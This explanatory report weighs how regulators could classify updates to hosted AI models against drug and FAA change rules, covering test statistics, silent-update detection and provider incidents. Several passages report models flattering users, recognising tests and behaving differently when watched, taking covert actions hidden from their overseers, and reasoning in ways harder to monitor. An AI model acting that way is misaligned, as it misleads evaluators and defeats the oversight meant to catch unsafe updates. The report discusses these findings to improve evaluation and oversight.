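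Most ways of classifying a change in advance would handle this case badly. The update belonged in a low class by OpenAI's own estimate of its potential harm, and a change protocol that relied on OpenAI's existing tests would have allowed it. OpenAI has since added the missing test, which is a fair answer to the problem of sycophancy. But it already regarded sycophancy as a risk and discouraged it in its published rules for model behaviour. If a developer can fail to test for a fault it has already discussed, it is even less likely to have a test ready for one that nobody has thought of.

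### How many clean tests are enough

AI developers could rely on tests of the updated model instead of a forecast, as makers of biological drugs do when they show that a changed product is comparable to the original. In some respects, AI developers are better placed to run such tests. Genzyme enrolled only four babies in its comparison of two enzymes, but an AI developer can send the same 100,000 requests to the old and new models without putting users at risk.

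The number of tests matters because a rare failure can easily escape notice. Suppose that a model fails on a proportion p of requests, and that a tester draws n requests independently from those that users will send. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

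(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

By the rule of three, if a tester sees no failures in n trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if there are no failures in 3,000 trials, the true rate is below about 0.1%, with the same confidence.

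| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 10 |

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary trial would probably have missed the blood disorder linked to Eprex, but an AI provider can run 300,000 tests. A few hundred would be enough to find a common fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, if testers knew what to look for.

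A clean test result is weak evidence that an update has not made a very rare failure more common. Suppose that an update makes a dangerous answer a hundred times more likely, raising its rate from one in a million to one in 10,000. A set of 3,000 tests would still find no dangerous answers about 74% of the time (e^−0.3), so the provider could truthfully report that the old and new models had both passed.

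Somebody also has to judge the answers, and with 300,000 of them, the judge will usually be another AI model. If it wrongly reports a failure once in every 1,000 good answers, people will have to check about 300 false alarms. If it misses 20% of real failures, 3,000 tests with no reported failures provide only as much evidence as 2,400 would with a perfect judge, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. A judge with the same blind spot as the model might miss nearly all the failures of one kind, and more tests would not help.

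Repeating a small set of prompts is a more serious mistake. Suppose one prompt in every 1,000 always produces a dangerous answer and the rest never do. A tester who runs 100 prompts 3,000 times each has about a 90% chance of missing every dangerous prompt (0.999¹⁰⁰). The 300,000 safe results would then seem to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, although the true rate is 100 times that.

Testers can often find rare failures faster by searching for them than by sampling requests at random. For example, they can reword dangerous requests until the model answers one. But if they find no failures, they cannot use the rule of three to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because they did not choose requests the way users would. A regulator would need both kinds of test and could not simply add up the results.

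### Whether tests resemble use

The calculation assumes that the tester's requests resemble those that users will send. A representative sample is hard to assemble for a general-purpose model, and it can go out of date. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A test set built to match the earlier usage would have contained too few of the conversations in which flattery does the most damage.

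Even an accurate sample of requests may not be enough, because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. A tablet, by contrast, dissolves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The score was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising the tests.

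A model can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive its testers. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to respond to the style instead of the harm, so they behaved safely in settings that looked like tests and unsafely in realistic ones. The researchers built the loophole on purpose, so the experiment shows that training can produce this pattern but not how often it does so in commercial models.

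In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence. If it recognises a proportion q of n clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 ÷ [n(1 − q)] instead of 3 ÷ n. For example, if the model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit.

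To use that formula, testers would have to know q. They can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but this can underestimate q. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* summarises an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to take covert actions, which are actions hidden from the people they worked for. o4-mini's rate of covert actions fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, while the share of tests in which it mentioned being in a test rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. The researchers also showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Even if it prevented them completely, the extra mentions would have lowered the rate only to about 8.3%. Most of the fall must have had another cause, which could be better behaviour, awareness that the model did not express, or both.

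Models can recognise a test without saying so, and recent evidence makes this a practical concern. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. As they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), they trained one model to translate another's activations into ordinary text. They then trained a further model to reconstruct the activations from that text, to check how much it preserved. Because a fluent translation can still be wrong, they supported their main findings with other methods.

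Lindsey expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it harder to compare two versions of a model, because an update that makes a model better at recognising tests can lower its measured rate of misbehaviour without improving its conduct with real users.

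A test can still be valid when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model may behave just as it otherwise would. It may also suspect this in some real conversations, which would make the tests more like real use than they seem. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by using requests from real users, with private information removed, but they would still need a way to check whether the model could tell the difference.

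A developer can also look for an update's effects by comparing the new version with the old one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in open models, including emergent misalignment. The comparison can be made only after fine-tuning, and only by someone with the weights of both versions.

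## How often hosted models change, and who can tell

A rule for classifying changes has no effect on a change that nobody reports or notices. Drug companies must notify the FDA of every change to the conditions set out in a drug's approval, but no regulator receives such reports about a hosted AI model. Customers normally have to trust the provider's account of which model, instructions and filters produced a reply.

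### What providers promise

Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID". The guarantee does not cover the aliases that Anthropic accepts for some older models. In 2025, it typically moved those aliases to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, according to *Models overview*.

OpenAI keeps a public changelog and warns customers before it retires a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records, for example, that on 2 June 2026 the company told developers it would remove some older image models on 1 December. Six months is long enough to test a replacement. OpenAI gives less notice for preview models and reserves the right to retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

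OpenAI also tells developers to expect different behaviour when they move from one snapshot to another. Its API reference classes such differences as "backwards-compatible", alongside other changes that should not break a customer's software. That label makes sense for judging whether a program can still send requests and read the replies. A safety regulator would care more about what the replies contain, and might class the same change as much more serious.

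The model behind an alias can change often. Abraham and Bucknall traced DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months, roughly one every two months. DeepSeek recorded these updates in its release notes, so they were not silent.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

To find out how much providers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. They asked 29 questions, such as whether customers can lock the version they use and whether a safety evaluation names the version tested. They used public documents and ordinary API access, along with archived pages that showed what providers had published up to a year earlier. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8.

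One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how closely two raters would have agreed. The total also gives a machine-readable changelog as much weight as a way to trace a model to its safety evaluation. The answers to individual questions are more informative:

| What outsiders can find | Providers |
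|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix the version used | 5 of 9 |
| A central list showing where each alias points | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the provider's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
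| A way to match the model served to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not say which snapshot produced them. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest to matching its published results to a released version. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, and a customer cannot confirm that the API is serving the version named.

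A low score means outsiders could not find the information, not that a company hid a change or failed to test it. Some of the missing information would be easy to supply. Together AI, one of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall scored separately, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version, but must still trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

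Outsiders who run their own tests to fill the gap may face legal trouble. Six of the nine providers had terms that prohibited benchmarking or restricted competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere had the highest percentage score, 62.9%, after an adjustment for questions that did not apply to it, but its terms explicitly prohibited benchmarking.

### From benchmarks to a single token

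Users suspected silent changes well before anyone could test for them cheaply. In June 2023, amid complaints that OpenAI's models were getting worse, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI said that the models in the API were static and did not change without notice. Willison (2023) pointed out that this assurance did not cover ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which compared versions of the model on several benchmarks.

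That study became a standard reference for the idea that hosted models drift, but it did not catch a silent update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared openly different versions and that its method takes thousands of queries. Benchmark scores can also mislead, since a test may reject correct code because the model has started putting extra text around it. A later project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

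Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Before a model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, called log probabilities. A value of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. The method, log-probability tracking, works as follows:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
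2. The tester repeats the request, for instance ten times. The numbers vary slightly even if the model is unchanged, because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests and may use different chips.
3. Later, the tester collects a second set of replies in the same way.
4. For each token, the tester averages the log probabilities in each set. If a reply's list omits a token, the tester uses the lowest value in that list.
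5. The tester takes the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and averages these differences.

The result is the test statistic:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.40 and −2.60 to −0.62, −1.31 and −2.36. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.24, so S is 0.15.

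The tester uses a permutation test to decide whether 0.15 is more than ordinary variation. If the model has not changed, it should make no difference which replies came first. The tester therefore mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two equal sets and calculates S again, and repeats this many times. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester has good evidence that something changed.

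A meaningless one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and many other modifications affect all or most of a model's weights. The change therefore shows up even in replies unrelated to its purpose.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some on between 1 and 512 real conversations, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared their method with two alternatives:

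| Method | What it compares | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy figure is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, but their costs differ enormously. Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the loss of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions needed a loss of one in 16 and model equality testing a loss of half.

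All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less than full fine-tuning does. The benchmark models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, so the methods' exact sensitivity may differ on the largest commercial models.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

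They counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They did not use the p-value because, with a 5% threshold, hourly tests on 189 endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day even if nothing changed (189 × 24 × 0.05). The strict rule probably missed small changes and could not prove that the flagged ones were real, so the researchers asked some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

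Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can change how such a model behaves, even though the weights are public, because it chooses the software, hardware and numerical precision. Suspected changes were less frequent at the large developers, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none and xAI's 14 showed one in a combined 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring, while the other eight providers' endpoints showed 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years. OpenAI's result fits its assurance that API models stay fixed.

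These figures do not give a rate for hosted models in general, because only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also block the test without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the test's one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

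### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, B3IT, which needs only the text of the reply. It sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero, so that the model picks the most likely token. Most prompts then always produce the same first token, even after a small change to the model. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation determine which one the model picks. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing.

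The researchers find these prompts, which they call border inputs, by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then later collect three more replies to each. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, three replies will all be the same a quarter of the time. This would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵), assuming the replies are independent.

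On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change.

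One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The match supports the method, but it also shows that a detected change may have been announced, so a tester has to check the changelog before accusing a provider of concealment.

### What an alarm leaves open

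Neither method can show what caused a change or whether it is dangerous. An alarm might follow a new safety measure, a cheaper version of the model or a switch to different chips. In one case that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test asks a relay to make simple choices, such as picking a number, and compares the pattern of answers with the original provider's. It detected most substitutions of one model for another with 250 requests, at a cost of less than five cents. But a relay serving the right model could also fail if its settings or instructions had been altered.

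An official could use a cheap monitor to decide when to run expensive safety tests, but not to decide which class a change belongs to. One step of fine-tuning on a harmless conversation can trigger the monitor. A serious change may not trigger it if the change is in a part of the product the monitor does not cover, such as a chatbot's system prompt.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had three such incidents in 2025. In February someone changed its system prompt to stop it naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). On 14 May, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a picture of a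 dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and reversed it.

Users and journalists noticed the May change because the answers were bizarre. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a team to watch for problems 24 hours a day, and to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

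In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI traced the fault to an update in other software that brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If xAI's explanations are correct, a rule that applied only to changes in a model's weights would not have covered any of the three incidents.

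Publishing the system prompt makes changes to it easier to check, but other changes can still go unseen. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested xAI might be influencing the answers in other ways, such as fine-tuning.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a less conspicuous shift that autumn. Researchers had Grok 4 score ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and in October its scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. The researchers infer that the shift came from an unannounced change in configuration, but they could not see the configuration, and xAI published no explanation. Anyone monitoring only the API would probably have missed the shift, while people using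 the website received consistently more favourable verdicts on the pseudo-science.

### Faults that Anthropic did not know about

A duty to report changes assumes that the provider knows about them. In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong:

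- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
- **Token selection.** In late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each token and removed an old workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which sometimes discarded the likeliest token.

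The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and began deploying a fix for the routing on 4 September. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, as OpenAI's had missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared.

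An hourly outside monitor might not have done much better at first. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers at random, all 24 of a day's tests would have reached the right ones on about 82% of days (0.992²⁴). Such monitors are good at finding small changes that affect every request, but they can miss a change that affects few requests, even if it is large.

Anthropic had further trouble in spring 2026, this time with changes it had made deliberately. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the API. The first, which Anthropic announced to users, reduced the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug in it made Claude forgetful. The third added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its answers short, much like the hypothetical edit to the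 office assistant.

Anthropic had tested that line for several weeks and found no drop in performance. After complaints, it ran broader tests and found a 3% drop in one of them. It removed the line four days after releasing it. The company now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Speed, secrecy and reporting

Providers have good reasons to make some changes quickly. If people find a new way to get a model's help with a weapon, the provider should block it within hours, without waiting for a regulator to classify the fix. The provider also has reason to withhold the details, since a full description of a new filter could help people get around it. A company that adjusts its servers every day could also overwhelm customers with notices about changes that don't affect them.

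These arguments are stronger against prior approval and full publication than against reporting. Like a drug company that strengthens a warning on a label, an AI provider could make an urgent fix at once. It could then report the fix in a public log the same day and give the sensitive details only to a regulator.

A change log would not have listed Anthropic's routing fault of 5 August, because nobody at the company knew about it. Drug makers guard against unintended changes by testing each batch, and Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers could also track log-probabilities themselves. Providers could send far more requests than an outsider, and to every group of servers. Outsiders could still use the cheap tests to check a provider's change log, and ask for an explanation when an endpoint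 changes on a day with no entry.

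## When many small changes add up

A hosted model could end up far from the tested version through a series of changes that each look harmless, even if the provider logs every one accurately. The same can happen to an aircraft if the regulator compares each change only with the version just before it. In American aviation, raising a transport airplane's design weight by more than 10% typically counts as a significant change. If the FAA judged each increase alone, a manufacturer could raise the weight by 9% eight times and nearly double it (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99) without crossing the limit.

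Even if the manufacturer isn't trying to avoid the rule, a series of modest changes to an airplane that already flew well would make the original tests less reliable evidence about the airplane in production. The FDA avoids this problem for a tablet's lubricant by measuring each change from the approved composition. This is harder for an aircraft because many properties change at once, and some, such as how the crew works with the automation, can't be expressed as a percentage.

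### How the FAA counts earlier changes

The FAA takes earlier changes into account when it decides whether a change is significant. In its circular, the FAA gives the example of weight increases of 3%, 4% and 5%, which count together as about 12% (12.5% if each percentage applies to the weight just before it). Each increase is below the 10% limit, but the third takes the total past it.

Earlier changes stop counting once the manufacturer brings the certification basis for the affected areas up to the latest standards. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) gives an example in its first report. A manufacturer lengthens the fuselage and raises the maximum take-off weight by 9%, later replaces the cockpit displays, and then adds another 10% to the weight. If the standards applied to loads and structure have stayed the same throughout, the FAA should assess the last step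 as a 19% increase. The new displays make no difference because they did not affect the structure. If the manufacturer had met the latest structural standards at the first step, only the final 10% would count.

The reset is reasonable because by then someone has shown that the heavier structure meets current rules. But it applies to one area at a time, so an airplane's structure, engines and flight deck can each have met newer standards at different times without anyone having re-examined the whole airplane since it was first approved.

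That matters for the separate question of whether a change is substantial and so requires a new type certificate. Applicants have generally compared the changed airplane with the baseline product, which is the approved configuration they are about to alter. That configuration may already include decades of changes. The committee found the FAA's policy on which configuration to use for the comparison "silent, confusing, or conflicting".

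### The reform after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which covers changed products in Section 117. Meanwhile, aviation authorities from several countries were reviewing the rule in the Changed Product Rule International Authorities Working Group, which published its proposals in 2022.

The working group wanted objective criteria for a substantial change and a fixed point of comparison, which it called the reference type design. This is a configuration for which the maker has shown that the entire product complies, as when a design is first certified. According to the committee, the working group believed this was the original intent of section 21.19 and that practice had departed from it.

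The FAA set up the committee in April 2024 to consider section 117 and the working group's recommendations. Its tasks included trying the draft criteria on past projects and finding ways to evaluate each change as part of an integrated aircraft. The committee reported in December 2024, and the FAA asked for more detail in July 2025. The committee responded with its addendum in July 2026.

A simple limit on thrust or weight would have been easiest to apply. The working group saw that it would be predictable but could be unfair, because some designers leave more room for growth than others. The committee agreed, citing Cessna's 560XL business jet, which had grown by up to 87% in weight or thrust since the first certificate, and Airbus's single-aisle airliners, which had grown by about 30%. None of this growth had led to a substantially complete new investigation, and the committee found it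 difficult to say how much more either design could grow before one became necessary. Extra thrust alone mostly reopens questions about performance, handling and loads.

### Three characteristics out of five

The committee instead proposed counting how many of an aircraft's main characteristics have changed. For transport airplanes, a change or an accumulation of changes would be substantial if it affected at least three of these five:

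| Characteristic | What would count |
|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | For example, moving the engines from tail to wing, or replacing an all-metal airframe with an all-composite one |
| Airframe and structure | Any one of several changes, including more than 40% in fuselage length, 30% in exposed wing area or 20% in fuselage circumference |
| Systems | Accumulated changes to critical systems that extensively affect the overall architecture or the crew's interface with the airplane |
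| Propulsion | An engine that works on different principles |
| Thrust or weight | A change of more than 45% in either |

The committee applied the test to 37 transport-airplane changes that it listed as not substantial, one of them hypothetical. Three met the test. One of those three combined a 57% increase in maximum weight, a 43% larger wing and tail, and a new flight deck, and would have needed a new certificate under the proposed rule.

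The other 34 would have kept their old classification, partly because a very large change in one characteristic counts no more than a change just over the limit. In one case the fuselage had grown by 41%, the wing area by 40%, the maximum weight by 66% and the take-off thrust by 109%, but these changes affected only two characteristics. The airplane had also gained a glass cockpit, digital engine control and new flight-control functions, which the committee considered evolutionary changes to the systems, without a new architecture. An assessor who judged the systems changes more strictly would have counted a third characteristic and reached the opposite result, so the test still depends on judgement where a numerical limit would be hardest to set.

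The committee chose the thresholds using past projects, design experience and expectations about future projects, so most past decisions pass, as expected. Using past projects this way is a fair way to make the rule predictable if the past decisions were sound, but it cannot show whether they were sound.

### Why new systems alone would not be enough

A change to the systems could never be substantial by itself under this test. The committee accepted that replacing mechanical controls with electronic ones could require a full investigation of the systems, but argued that engineers could still rely on much of the evidence about the rest of the airplane. It found that none of the many systems projects of the previous 20 years had led to an investigation beyond the systems unless the manufacturer had also made other large changes.

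This follows from the wording of section 21.19, which concerns the amount of work, not the severity of the danger. For the same reason, the reform would not have singled out a function like MCAS, which was a small part of the 737 MAX's design. The international reviewers of the MAX had criticised the existing guidance for not treating software changes as substantial. The committee's proposal addresses this criticism only in part, by letting systems account for one of the three characteristics.

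The Aircraft Electronics Association, a voting member, objected that autopilots and automatic landing were odd examples of changes that could help make an airplane's redesign substantial, though it said it might have misread the method. The examples count only when they come with a comprehensive redesign of other systems.

In its examples for helicopters, the 2026 addendum by the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee classifies avionics and flight-deck software updates as not significant, on the grounds that software changes "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards". The classification holds only if the update does not affect the crew's interface or require new verification methods. The word "generally" is important because an update that gave an existing function more authority might create a hazard without changing the displays.

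The committee relies on the search for affected areas to catch such cases. It proposes classifying each area as directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. The applicant must resolve every undetermined area before the certification plan is final, and if its investigation is inconclusive, the area counts as affected. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but it only works for areas that someone has thought to list.

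### The dispute over a fixed reference design

Regulators in the working group want to measure accumulated change from the reference type design so that a manufacturer cannot move the starting point with every new model. The committee wrote in 2024, and again in 2026, that it generally opposed using a reference other than the baseline product. It fears that a fixed reference would discourage improvements, including ones that make aircraft safer.

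The committee was partly concerned about airplanes already in production. Many were near or beyond the proposed limits when measured from their original designs, so even a modest upgrade could require a new certificate. The manufacturer might then also have to meet the latest rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency, and could abandon a useful improvement because the airplane failed a noise standard. The committee also found approved engine conversions that raised small airplanes' power by 73% to 188% over the original design, in some cases helping them climb clear of obstacles. It recommended exempting airplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats from the test until someone had studied the effects.

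The proposed rule text would address much of this concern. It would exempt design changes that correct an unsafe condition or improve safety, changes needed to keep meeting environmental rules, and conversions for special uses such as firefighting. It would also exempt any project whose maker applied within five years of the rule taking effect. Products already past the limits could keep growing by up to 10% in each measured characteristic. A safety fix alone would therefore rarely require a new certificate. But manufacturers often combine safety improvements with commercial ones, and a new flight deck introduced with a longer fuselage might not be exempt.

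The last exemption covers "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". This would let officials handle unforeseen cases, but it could also bring back the inconsistent decisions that the objective test was meant to end.

The two sides moved closer on how a manufacturer could establish a new reference design. In 2024 the committee wanted to allow some older standards in the new reference, as long as the design met the safety objectives of the newer ones. The working group insisted that the whole product comply with a single dated set of standards, without exceptions. By 2026 the committee had accepted that requirement as a compromise, provided the FAA adopted the concept. One certificate could have several reference designs, which suits manufacturers that develop a family of aircraft in separate branches.

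The committee asked in return that delays should not move the date of those standards. In its example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023, expects to finish in December 2027, and runs two years late. The changed and affected areas must then meet the standards of February 2025, but the reference design would still use those of 2023. Otherwise, a manufacturer that had shown the entire airplane to comply could lose the benefit because of a delay and have to repeat work on parts it had not changed.

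In 2024 the committee would have compared the product with its reference design after any major change, but the 2026 addendum requires the comparison only after a significant one, which leaves a gap. Suppose an airplane's thrust is 44% above the reference, and its maker has just brought the affected areas up to the latest standards. Another 5% would take it past the 45% limit. But because the count for significance has restarted, that increase might not be significant, and nobody would have to make the comparison until a larger change came along.

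### The votes and the FAA's position

No committee member voted against the report or the addendum. In 2024, 12 of the 25 voting members concurred with the report as written, 11 concurred with comments, and two did not submit a ballot. In 2026, 16 of 23 concurred with the addendum as written, six concurred with a comment or exception, and one did not vote.

This agreement is within the industry. The voting members came from manufacturers, suppliers, firms that modify aircraft, and trade associations, while foreign regulators attended as observers. Some of the support came with reservations. Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft airplanes, complained in 2024 that revisions in the final days had left too little time for a full review, and warned that the wording might not always match what members intended. The committee urged the FAA to delay the reference type design until more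 work was done on it.

In July 2026, more than five years after Congress passed section 117, the FAA had not yet committed to the concept, and the committee prefaced its advice with "If the FAA proceeds". The starting point for measuring accumulated change was still unsettled. On 26 June the FAA had published a different proposal, "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization", which it describes as deregulatory. The FAA expects that proposal to reduce the time and cost of certifying new and changed products, partly through fewer exemptions and special conditions.

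### Rolling and fixed baselines for AI

A trigger based on an AI model's measured behaviour also needs a starting point from which to measure change. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in a fixed test, and its provider must carry out a full safety evaluation if an update moves that rate by more than two percentage points. Each update lowers the rate by one point.

| Version | Refusal rate | Change from the previous version | Change from the first version |
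|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 95% | | |
| Update 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 92% | 1 point | 3 points (trigger met) |
| Update 12 | 83% | 1 point | 12 points |

The provider never has to do the evaluation with a rolling baseline, which compares each version with the one before. With a fixed baseline, it must do so at the third update, when the model answers 8% of the dangerous requests, up from 5% originally. Without intervention, the share would reach 17% by the twelfth update.

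A fixed baseline also makes gradual drift easier to distinguish from chance. If the test contains 1,000 independently chosen requests, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about one percentage point. A one-point fall could easily be chance, but a three-point fall is about 2.7 times the standard error and unlikely to be. If performance fell by one point in each of three updates, a provider that compared each version only with the previous one could honestly report every time that it had found no clear change.

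The starting point cannot stay fixed forever, because eventually the provider will have evaluated a later version just as thoroughly. Aviation's reference type design suggests a suitable condition for moving it: the provider repeats the full evaluation on the new version, without carrying over old results. That condition is not enough by itself, because if the provider evaluated the model after every third update and adopted the lower refusal rate as the new starting point, the rate would still fall to 83% after four rounds. Someone also has to decide whether the lower rate is acceptable, or set a minimum that applies to any series of updates.

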